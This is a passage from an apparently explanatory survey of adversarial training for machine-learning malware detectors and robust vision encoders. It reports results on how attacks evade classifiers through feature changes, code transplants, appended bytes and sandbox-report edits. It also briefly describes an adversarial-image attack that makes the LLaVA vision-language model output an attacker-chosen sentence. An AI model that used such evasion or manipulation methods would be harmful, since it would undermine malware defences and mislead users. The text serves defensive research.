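|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

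Every network resists the attack it was trained on, but most fail badly against at least one other. The clearest case is the network trained with BCA, which is trained on malware with a few added calls and has no defence when an attack adds many at once. Training with rFGSM generalises best, probably because random rounding produces more varied examples. It used about four times as many distinct malware vectors as normal training.

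Al-Dujaili and colleagues describe the rFGSM network as robust to the Grosse attack too, although more than a third of the malware still evaded it. False alarms are a bigger problem, since the normally trained network flagged 8.2% of benign programs and the rFGSM network flagged 11.8%. At a threshold that kept false alarms low enough for everyday use, much more malware would evade both networks.

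### Mixtures of attacks and PAD

If a network resists mainly the attack it trained on, it makes sense to train on several. Li and Li (2020) ran several attacks on each malicious app during training and kept the result with the highest loss. The trained network resisted a range of attacks, but Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out in *PAD* that it remained vulnerable to an iterated version of this mixture, in which each round starts from the previous round's best result.

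PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) tries to give the training attack a firmer basis. Gradient steps on an ordinary network can end at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere. PAD changes what the attack maximises so that there is only one peak. It adds a second network, the adversary detector ψ, whose output is low for ordinary apps and grows as a feature vector moves away from them. If ψ exceeds a threshold, the system doesn't accept a "benign" verdict from the malware detector. An attacker then has to fool both networks, and the inner attack becomes

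$$\max_{x'} \; F(x') - \lambda\,\psi(x')$$

F is the malware detector's loss and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to hiding from the adversary detector.

The convergence argument depends on how these two functions curve. PAD builds ψ from layers that make it convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere. In the theory, its curvature is at least some value M in every direction. The malware detector uses smooth activation functions, so the curvature of F is at most some value L. Subtracting λψ removes at least λM of curvature, so the whole expression curves downwards everywhere if λM > L. For example, if L is 2 and M is 1, λ = 3 leaves a curvature of at most −1. A function like that has a single peak, and gradient steps lead to it.

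Training takes PGD steps under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and after each step keeps the change that raises the objective most. Li and colleagues also let the attack alter features freely, even where the same change to a real app would require side-effect features. A detector that resists this larger set of changes also resists the realistic ones, as Pierazzi and colleagues had argued, but considering more changes may reduce accuracy.

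The guarantee is only that, if λ is large enough, the attack finds the worst case of the penalised objective over continuous values. Real feature vectors contain only zeros and ones, and finding the best change among those is intractable in general, even for a linear model. Finding the worst case during training also does not ensure that the detector handles it correctly afterwards, and only testing can show whether it does.

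In their own tests on Malscan, a collection of Android apps, Li and colleagues report that PAD was at least 83.45% accurate under 27 attacks and lost less than 2.2 percentage points of accuracy when there was no attack. The exception was a mimicry attack, which copies the features of benign apps and keeps the best of several attempts.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested eight Android detectors on Malscan, including networks trained with rFGSM, Li and Li's mixture, or PAD. They argued that earlier tests had used too few steps, the same settings for every defence, and crude rounding.

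Rounding can make a successful attack appear to fail. If an attack fools the detector by raising five features from 0 to 0.4, for example, rounding at 0.5 sets all five back to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the changes by size, set the features to 1 one at a time, and stop as soon as the detector classifies the sample as benign. With CW, which tends to produce small fractional changes, this raised the success rate against an undefended network from 49% to 100%.

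Their own attack, σ-binary, also tries to change as few features as possible. The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth stand-in:

$$\tilde{d} = \sum_{i} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With a small σ, each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a changed one. The attack takes up to 10,000 steps and knows about the adversary detector where there is one. The table shows its success rate by the number of features it may change, out of 10,000. For detectors with an adversary detector, any app that it flags counts as malicious:

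| Defence | Benign apps flagged | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Convex adversary detector, no adversarial training | 10.6% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| rFGSM training | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Mixture of attacks | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| PAD | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

No defence withstood attacks that could make unlimited changes. When attacks were limited to ten changes, the three adversarially trained detectors stopped between about half and three quarters of them. The other four defences, including the convex adversary detector, only add a way to detect adversarial examples, and more than 90% of the attacks evaded each of them under the same limit.

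These results don't support the idea that PAD's theory makes it more robust. Its convex adversary detector gave no protection until adversarial training was added, and the simpler mixture of attacks did better at both 10 and 50 changes. Attackers who don't know about the adversary detector succeed against PAD only 3.3% of the time, but those who do know about it succeed 94.6% of the time.

PAD lost most of its apparent robustness even without σ-binary. In the same tests, ℓ2 PGD succeeded against it 79.9% of the time, while the original study reported accuracy of at least 83.45%, which implies success rates below 17%. More steps, tuned settings and better rounding probably explain much of the difference. The first robust segmentation networks had failed in much the same way.

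Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only feature vectors, so some of their adversarial examples may not correspond to any working app. But a real attacker isn't limited to ten changes, since transplanting one piece of code can add many features.

### Training on real Windows programs

Lucas and colleagues avoided the gap between vectors and programs by training MalConv on altered program files. They used three existing attacks, which move blocks of code (displacement), swap or reorder instructions (replacement), and append bytes to the end of the file.

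The dataset contains 278,316 Windows files, 222,653 of them for training. The attacks work only on files that a tool can disassemble into instructions, so only about 101,000 of the training files could be altered. Each training batch contained four original files and four adversarial examples made against the current network.

The obstacle was time. In earlier work, a replacement attack took 4,424 seconds per file on average. One pass through the training data takes 55,000 batches, so

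$$4{,}424 \text{ s} \times 4 \times 55{,}000 \approx 973 \text{ million s} \approx 31 \text{ years}$$

Lucas and colleagues shortened the attacks' running time in three ways. They stopped displacement and replacement attacks after at most ten iterations instead of 200, where an iteration is one pass through the program's functions. They removed unnecessary work from the attack code, which cut the time for a five-iteration replacement attack from 2,116 to 132 seconds. They also spread the attacks over more than 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers. Appending bytes took only a few seconds per file, so that attack could still run for up to 200 iterations.

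At 132 seconds per file, one pass would still take a single worker about eleven months, but it would take 140 workers about two and a half days. In practice, a pass took between one and ten days. Parallel work alone would have cut the 31 years to about 80 days.

### Which attacks does MalConv then resist?

For testing, Lucas and colleagues ran the attacks again on each retrained network, with full knowledge of it and up to 200 iterations. An attack succeeded if it pushed the malware's score below that network's own threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. The table gives success rates after one full pass of training. For displacement and appended bytes, they are averages over attacks that may enlarge the file by 1%, 3% or 5%:

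| Training examples | Displacement | Replacement | Appended bytes | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| Replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95.4% |
| Appended bytes, 1% of file size | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

The displacement and replacement rows average four networks trained with different numbers of attack iterations. The best individual networks, both trained on ten-iteration attacks, cut displacement from 90% to 5% and replacement from 26% to 6%.

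Training on one attack helped against another when the two make similar changes. Displacement and appended bytes both insert bytes chosen to mislead the network, and training on either gave some protection against the other. Training on replacement gave almost no protection against the other attacks. The network trained on all three attacks was nearly as robust to displacement and replacement as the networks trained on each alone, and it was more robust to appended bytes than the network trained only on those. However, it missed 8.8% of unaltered malware, while the original network missed 3.9%.

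Training on random changes of the same kinds was much less effective than training on guided examples. Random displacement lowered the success rate of displacement attacks only from 90% to 78%, while guided examples with the same number of iterations lowered it to 13%. For appended bytes, the success rate was 79% after training on random examples and 30% after training on guided ones. Random replacement had no effect. By contrast, random objects on car roofs had worked nearly as well as adversarial ones for training the LiDAR detector PIXOR. Guided malware examples took at most a fifth longer to make than random ones for displacement and appended bytes, and less than a third of the time for replacement.

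Short attacks gave most of the benefit:

| Displacement iterations in training | Time per file | Success of 200-iteration attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 s | 30% |
| 3 | 45 s | 16% |
| 5 | 63 s | 13% |
| 10 | 101 s | 9% |

Most of the robustness came from the first 10,000 batches, but stopping there harmed detection. With displacement training, the true positive rate was 89.8% after 10,000 batches and recovered to 94.8% after 55,000, so much of the later training went into relearning to detect ordinary malware.

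Training on stronger adversarial examples can make detection worse. When training used appended bytes of up to 5% of the file size, the TPR fell from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks then succeeded 94% of the time. Most of those successes came from poor detection, since the network already missed 83% of unaltered malware. Training with additions of only 1% avoided this drop and still protected against larger additions. With displacement training, the TPR stayed at 95% for all three sizes.

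Adversarial training also compares well with a simpler defence, which hides a random quarter of a program's executable bytes before classification. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, hiding bytes lowered the success rate of displacement attacks only from 86% to 65%, and it reduced the true positive rate from 96% to 56%.

### How far the MalConv results reach

Segmentation networks trained on similar half-clean batches had lost their robustness under stronger attacks. MalConv stayed robust to displacement and replacement attacks that ran for at least twenty times as many iterations as in training. The attack that appends bytes was limited to 200 iterations in both training and testing. But all three attacks use the network's gradients, so they could miss weaknesses that the gradients don't reveal.

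Another test used an attack that needs no gradients and makes changes that were not used in training, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. The network trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of the attacked files, compared with 23% for the original network.

The main tests used 100 malicious files, none larger than 512 KB. Lucas and colleagues repeated each attack five times, which reduces the effect of randomness in the attack but not in the choice of files. A success rate of 14% could easily be seven points higher or lower on another sample, so the small differences between networks mean little. They also ran the three attacks separately, although an attacker could combine them.

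The attacks work only on 32-bit programs that aren't packed. A packed program's code stays compressed or encrypted until the program runs, and about a quarter of the test files are packed. The original network still caught 93% of the packed malware, but nobody attacked those files. A second network, AvastNet, followed the same pattern as MalConv when trained on displacement or replacement, although every attack succeeded more often against AvastNet.

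### Learning how to attack: REPLICANT

Adversarial training for Android malware can use feature vectors while allowing only changes that an attacker could make to a real app. Once researchers know which features each transplanted piece of benign code adds, they can train on combinations of these additions without building every app. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) trained classifiers this way with 3,143 code pieces.

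The transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues greedily adds the pieces that most lower the malicious score. REPLICANT instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward which piece to add next. The learned strategy also works on apps and classifiers it hasn't seen. In tests where the attacker could submit each app up to 20 times and learned only whether the classifier flagged it, REPLICANT got 78.8% of malware past the classifiers, compared with 65.2% for the greedy attack.

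For adversarial training, REPLICANT can see the classifier's scores, and its reward is the drop in the malicious score. Training runs for 15 rounds. Each round trains a new attacker against the current classifier, adds all the adversarial examples it produces along the way to the training data, and retrains the classifier. McFadden and colleagues did the same with the greedy attack and then tested seven classifiers against both. The table shows attack success rates for five of them and the average over all seven:

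| Classifier | Greedy training, greedy attack | Greedy training, REPLICANT attack | REPLICANT training, greedy attack | REPLICANT training, REPLICANT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 100% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 49.3% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 13.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| HCC (neural network) | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
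| Average of all seven | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

On average, REPLICANT training protects better against both attacks, including the greedy attack, which it never used. But an attacker who can choose either method still gets more than half of the malware past HCC, and for DeepDrebin, greedy training does slightly better in the worst case.

McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of REPLICANT's examples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices for the same app and classifier, while REPLICANT tries many different choices as it learns. The success of random rounding in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' study fits this explanation. But REPLICANT probably also supplies more examples per round, so variety may not be the only cause.

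Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware. In the first month after training, the average F1 score was 80.4 with normal training, 77.3 with greedy training and 74.8 with REPLICANT training. They don't report the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, so it is unclear how many attacks would succeed at that threshold.

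### New code pieces and newer apps

An attacker isn't limited to the code pieces that the defender knows. McFadden and colleagues tested this by training the classifiers with half of the pieces and then giving the attacker more and more of the other half. Against classifiers trained with it, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same pieces as the defender and 91.3% of the time when it had all of them. Greedy training did even worse, with the attacker's success rate rising from 49.5% to 96.1%. Robustness therefore depended on knowing the attacker's options, and a defender would have to keep retraining as new ones appeared.

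Software also changes. A classifier trained on apps from one year gets worse on later apps, attacked or not. A common remedy is active learning, in which an analyst regularly labels the new apps that the classifier is least sure about and the classifier retrains on them. McFadden and colleagues did this every month with 400 apps. They also tried a version, robust active learning, that runs one round of REPLICANT training on the new malware each month. The table gives the F1 score over three years and the success rate of a REPLICANT attacker with full access:

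| Training and updates | F1 score, unaltered apps | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Normal training, active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| REPLICANT training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| REPLICANT training, active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| REPLICANT training, robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Updating a hardened classifier on ordinary apps gradually undid its robustness, but adding new adversarial examples each month prevented this. Detection remained far below its first-month level in every case.

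The success rates near zero are too optimistic, because the attacker in this test kept the strategy it had learned at the start while the classifiers changed. Even without updates, REPLICANT-trained classifiers let through 0.1% of these attacks, versus 9.9% in the earlier comparison, where the attacker apparently learned against the hardened classifier. It is unknown how well robust active learning would withstand an attacker who also retrains every month.

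## Can malware detectors be hardened with examples that would not run?

Working adversarial programs take a long time to make, even with the shortcuts that made adversarial training of MalConv possible. But a defender uses adversarial examples only as training data, and a detector can learn from an altered file or feature vector that would not run as a program. If training on such examples protected a detector as well as training on working programs does, adversarial training for malware would take far less computation.

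Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much time unrealistic examples could save. AIMED, an attack that edits Windows malware and runs each version in a sandbox, took 45 seconds per example, while PGD on the feature vector took 0.002 seconds. However, none of PGD's vectors satisfied even the simple rules that link a program's features, such as the rule that a program can't import more individual functions than its total number of imports.

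### Text, botnet traffic and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack realistic if its results could exist as sensible text, network traffic or working programs. They hardened classifiers with equal numbers of realistic or unrealistic examples, then tested them against realistic attacks on three tasks:

- **Text.** A language model classifies film reviews, tweets and news. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms.
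- **Botnet traffic.** A neural network looks for traffic from hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack is PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, changes related features together, so that the number of packets still fits the number of bytes.
- **Windows malware.** A random forest uses 24,222 features. The unrealistic attacks are PGD and MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that can obey known rules about the features but doesn't produce a program. The realistic attack is AIMED.

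The table gives robust accuracy under TextFooler, FENCE or AIMED. The unrealistic examples for malware come from PGD:

| Data | Normal training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
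| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on misspelled text gave some protection, but much less than training on synonym substitutions. In the botnet tests, training on PGD examples protected as well as training on FENCE examples. For malware, PGD examples made almost no difference, and MoEvA2 examples lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 75.8%, although they obeyed all the known rules. Using four times as many unrealistic examples didn't help with text or malware.

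The perfect botnet scores call for some caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how much normal traffic the hardened detectors flag, and a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The malware comparison is slightly uneven too. A random forest has no gradients, so they computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, whereas AIMED can attack any classifier directly. They also retrained the forest on a fixed set of examples instead of generating new ones as the model changed.

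### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how closely the unrealistic changes resemble the realistic ones. They compare the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a simple detector adds 3 to a program's score for a call that encrypts files and subtracts 1 for each of two harmless entries. The gradient says to change the three features in the proportions −3, +1 and +1. Ransomware needs the encryption call, so its author can only add the harmless entries, a change of 0, +1 and +1. The cosine similarity is

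$$\frac{(-3)(0) + (1)(1) + (1)(1)}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.43$$

Training on examples from PGD, the gradient-based attack, would mostly prepare the detector for the loss of a feature that the attacker can't remove. In the real malware test, the changes made by PGD and AIMED had an average similarity of 0.39. The corresponding similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text.

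To compare sizes, they divide the distance an attack moves an example by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here x is the original, x̂ is the altered version and x^nn is that nearest example. The average was 42.26 for AIMED but only 0.02 for PGD. AIMED's average may not be typical. The published table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is also 0.02. Neither standard deviation is plausible, so the table probably swaps them. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's average.

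In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. This helps explain why training on one attack protected against the other.

The explanation is less convincing for the other measurements. DeepWordBug and TextFooler make changes of similar size and direction, yet training on DeepWordBug's misspellings gave far less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples are more varied. In two of the botnet collections, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet training on PGD's examples still worked. With only three tasks and several possible explanations, the study can't establish which property matters most. It also doesn't show whether larger unrealistic changes would have protected the malware detector.

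### AutoRobust: editing the report instead of the program

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, found the same weakness in gradient-based training, using a detector from a commercial antivirus product. The detector reads a sandbox report, which lists the files, registry keys (stored Windows settings), commands and system functions that a program used. Each sandbox run lasts 150 seconds. Their training method, AutoRobust, makes 50,000 to 200,000 changes in each of 15 rounds, and running a new program after every change would take between

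$$50{,}000 \times 15 \times 150\text{ s} \approx 3.6 \text{ years} \quad\text{and}\quad 200{,}000 \times 15 \times 150\text{ s} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

They put the average at about seven years. AutoRobust avoids this by editing the reports directly, which takes 45 hours on average.

AutoRobust only makes edits to the report that a modified program could cause. It can add entries to any section and rename files, registry keys and similar items, but it can't delete entries or replace system functions, because that could break the program. If it renames "malicious.exe" to "hello.exe", it also changes the name everywhere else in the report, including in the commands that start the file. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues checked the procedure on a few real programs by changing their system calls while they ran in the sandbox.

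A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the type of edit, the section and the kind of replacement text, and earns a reward for lowering the malicious score. After each round, the detector retrains on original and edited reports, and a new agent starts from scratch. The table gives results for the version that separates malware from benign programs:

| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Attack success, up to 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
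|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. A second version, which identifies the malware family, gave similar results. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say little about how they set up the gradient-based training, so it is hard to judge whether a better version would have done more.

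The final test was partly independent of training. A new agent was trained against the finished detector, and both were then tested on reports that neither had seen. This is much better than replaying old examples, because agents from earlier rounds often failed against a retrained detector. But the new agent chose from the same set of edits as the training agents, so the test covers only new combinations of known edits. In the REPLICANT tests on Android malware, robustness nearly vanished when the attacker gained code pieces that the defender hadn't used.

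Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector resists attack with probability p if and only if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p, which is close to restating the definition. The proof would guarantee robustness only if the agent had found the best possible attack, and reinforcement learning can't ensure that. The data are also narrow, since all the malware came from three families and ran without a network connection.

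### GreedyBlock: training on broken files

Training on files that don't run has worked better for detectors that read raw bytes, but not with every method. In their 2023 study of MalConv, Lucas and colleagues tried Greedy training, which alters half of the files in each batch by changing bytes at random positions, including in the program's code, to values that mislead the network. This breaks the program but avoids the slow analysis needed to keep it working. The resulting network was only slightly more robust than the original and missed much more unaltered malware.

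Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, suspected that the broken files differed too much from real ones and that the network relied too heavily on single bytes. Their new version, GreedyBlock training, makes four changes:

- It puts the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks, as attacks do when they append bytes or move code. It places the blocks where the existing bytes most influence the network's decision.
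- It adds dropout, which sets a random share of the network's inputs and internal values to zero during training, so that the network can't depend on a few bytes.
- It alters one file per batch instead of half of them, so that ordinary files have more influence on training.
- It also tries smaller blocks and up to three passes through the data instead of one.

The method fills each block with random bytes, then improves them in up to ten gradient steps, converting each result to the nearest valid byte. It stops early if the network already misclassifies the file.

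The table compares the best network from each kind of training. For the displacement and appending attacks, it gives the success rate when the attacker may enlarge the file by 5%:

| Training | Replacement | Displacement | Appended bytes | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Working examples from all three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
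| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

No attack succeeded more than 17% of the time against the GreedyBlock network, which caught as much unaltered malware as the original network. It also resisted replacement attacks, even though swapping instructions is very different from inserting a block of bytes.

Lucas and colleagues report that, on average, GreedyBlock is 54% more robust than earlier methods, detects unaltered malware 7% better and needs 91% less computation. The first two numbers match its average lead, in percentage points, over five earlier methods, some of them very weak. The computing-time comparison leaves out Greedy training and training on appended bytes, which were both faster than GreedyBlock. Compared with the strongest earlier network, which was trained on all three attacks, GreedyBlock leads by 16 points in robustness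 and 5 points in detection, with 94% less computation.

Even this comparison favours GreedyBlock. Lucas and colleagues chose the best of 375 networks by their results on the same 100 malicious files used for the final comparison, while the earlier study tested only 39 networks. Some of GreedyBlock's lead may therefore come from having more networks to choose from. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the blocks from that of dropout or longer training. The tests used the same three kinds of attack as the earlier work, and GreedyBlock is designed to imitate two of them.

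### Predicting robustness without the slow attacks

Training 375 networks saves little time if each one needs a full test. A replacement attack takes about 15 minutes per file and a displacement attack about 8, so testing all the networks took several months. Lucas and colleagues looked for quicker measurements, which they call robustness proxies, to predict the results.

Some proxies measure how strongly and how smoothly the network's output depends on each byte, since robust image classifiers tend to have smoother gradients. Others measure how many important bytes someone must hide or restore to change the decision. The remaining proxies are the detection rate, the detection threshold and the success of the much quicker appending attack. Lucas and colleagues combined the most useful proxies in a linear formula, but they had to run the full attacks on some of the networks to set its weights.

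The predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with measured robustness in one test and 0.91 in another, where 1 would be perfect. Fully attacking only 50 to 110 of the 375 networks, depending on the procedure, was almost always enough to find one as robust as the best of them all. One procedure also used the predictions to stop training weak networks early, which cut training by about 40%.

Lucas and colleagues define robustness as 100% minus the success rate of the strongest attack. This is often the appending attack, whose success rate is also one of the proxies, and that overlap partly explains the correlations. But the proxies also predicted the success of replacement and displacement attacks fairly well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.96. The proxies are better at rejecting poor networks than at ranking good ones. Among the twelve networks that survived early stopping, the correlation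 between predicted and measured robustness was only 0.06.

### When do broken examples protect?

Neither AutoRobust nor GreedyBlock trained on working programs, so the examples don't have to run. It is more useful to ask whether they change the detector's input in ways an attacker could. AutoRobust ensures this by allowing only feasible edits. GreedyBlock breaks the program, but the block of misleading bytes it feeds the network is much like one an attacker could append. PGD on hand-designed features often makes changes that no program could produce. The botnet detector was an exception because both attacks relied on the same feature.

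The proof by Pierazzi and colleagues doesn't help here, because it applies only to a detector that resists all allowed feature vectors. Training on PGD examples mainly hardens the detector against the vectors PGD finds, which may be far from those attackers can reach.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) report a broad comparison of Android detectors. They find that realistic examples help preserve clean accuracy but improve robustness only under some conditions, which depend on the classifier and its features. Adversarial training works better with a small set of features that most apps use than with a huge set whose values are almost all zero. They also conclude that robustness depends more on the alignment of features than on a smooth decision boundary. They study alignment by counting how often training and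 a realistic attack each change the same feature, which is a more direct check than comparing average directions.

Unlike Dyrmishi and colleagues, Bostani and colleagues find that more adversarial examples can improve robustness considerably. Both findings could be right, since extra examples are unlikely to help if they keep changing the wrong features. Bostani and colleagues also recommend judging a defence by how much it improves on the undefended model. By that standard, AIMED training did very well in the earlier malware test, removing 80% of the errors that the undefended forest made under attack.

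A defender with a few realistic attacks could use them to learn which changes are possible. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggested building such knowledge into faster attacks, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses a similar idea to design the detector itself. Its method, ERDALT, learns from example attacks what the attacker can change, then combines a preprocessing step with a monotonic classifier. The experiments show a trade-off between robustness and detection. The protection also depends on how well the example attacks represent later ones.

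*Phantomware* (October 2026) goes further and creates training examples without any attack. It is meant for new malware families with very few known samples. In a test with 57 families, MalConv trained on only five samples of a family missed 10.5% of that family's next variants on average. *Phantomware* takes a benign program's embedding g, the list of 128 numbers that MalConv computes from the file, and moves it towards the new family:

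$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\,\Delta$$

Δ points from the benign programs towards the malware and gives more weight to the numbers that best separate them. The distance α varies at random between 0.1 and 1. Only MalConv's last layer is retrained on these points, so the method needs little computation and works even with a single malware sample. The paper reports better detection of new variants and robustness against adversarial malware. However, the method does not ensure that the artificial points correspond to changes an attacker could make, and the layers that turn bytes into embeddings stay the same. An attacker may therefore still be able to exploit those layers, so it is important to test the retrained detector with attacks designed against it.

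## Do other refinements from image classification help on these tasks?

*Phantomware* retrains the last layer of a malware detector and keeps the layers below it. Developers of vision systems often similarly reuse a backbone that others have already made robust and train the rest of the network on ordinary images. If the backbone stayed robust after this training, a new task would need no adversarial training of its own.

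### Does a robust backbone stay robust under normal training?

The detectors and segmentation networks that gained so much from robust backbones also went through adversarial training afterwards. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, left that step out. They tested 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than attacks, and measured the share of its clean score that a network loses:

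$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean score on corrupted pictures}}{\text{score on clean pictures}}$$

A detector that scores 40 on clean pictures and 30 on corrupted ones loses 25% of its score. One that scores 30 and 24 loses only 20%, although it scores lower on both kinds of picture.

Part of the robustness carried over when the backbone was frozen. On COCO, noise reduced AP by 36% for a detector with an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with 16% for one with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on heavily altered images. But the drop was only 18% with Swin-T, a transformer of about the same size with no robustness training. Swin-T also had the smallest drop in both detection and segmentation when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the whole network, which can overwrite robust weights but doesn't change the architecture.

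Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four ResNet-50s that were adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 5, and concluded that the robustness of such networks doesn't transfer. The network with the smallest budget did best on corrupted ImageNet pictures but had the largest drop on COCO and ADE20K. Larger budgets gave smaller drops but also lower clean scores, and the relative measure makes that combination look better than it is. They didn't attack any of the fine-tuned networks, so the study doesn't show whether robustness to adversarial examples survives normal fine-tuning.

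### Replacing the image encoder in a vision-language model

Models that answer questions about pictures provide better evidence. Many of them use the image encoder from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar embeddings. The encoder stays frozen while the language model learns to use its output. Changing the encoder normally requires retraining everything that depends on it.

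Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoided this with a method called FARE, which makes the encoder robust while keeping its output nearly the same:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. The inner attack looks for an altered picture z whose new embedding is as far as possible from the original embedding of the clean picture. Training then pulls the two together. FARE needs no labels, and two rounds through ImageNet with ten-step PGD take only about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training took.

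An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet images with their class names. It compares only the directions of embeddings, so training could change an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) without affecting the loss. A language model that takes the raw embedding as input would then receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on. TeCoA also adapts the encoder to ImageNet's classes at the expense of others.

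Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, without retraining anything else. CIDEr measures how well a caption matches captions written by people, and can exceed 100:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5, with training budget | COCO captions (CIDEr), clean | Captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
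| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA and is about as robust when trained with the same perturbation budget. An attack that tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks, succeeded every time at 4/255 with the original CLIP and never with a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 attack steps because the attack succeeded much less often with 500.

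FARE does worse at a larger budget. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE for larger pictures and tested it at 8/255, twice its training budget. Its average caption score was 39.0 under a single 100-step attack, but 13.0 under a sequence of attacks that used several reference captions and attacked the surviving pictures again at higher numerical precision. Schlarmann and colleagues had already used a similar sequence, but only up to 4/255.

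Malik and colleagues then asked which robust encoders work best when the layers above them go through LLaVA's ordinary training. Some came from AdvXL, the large-scale adversarial training described in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The table gives average scores on two captioning collections and four collections of questions, with the stronger attack at 8/255:

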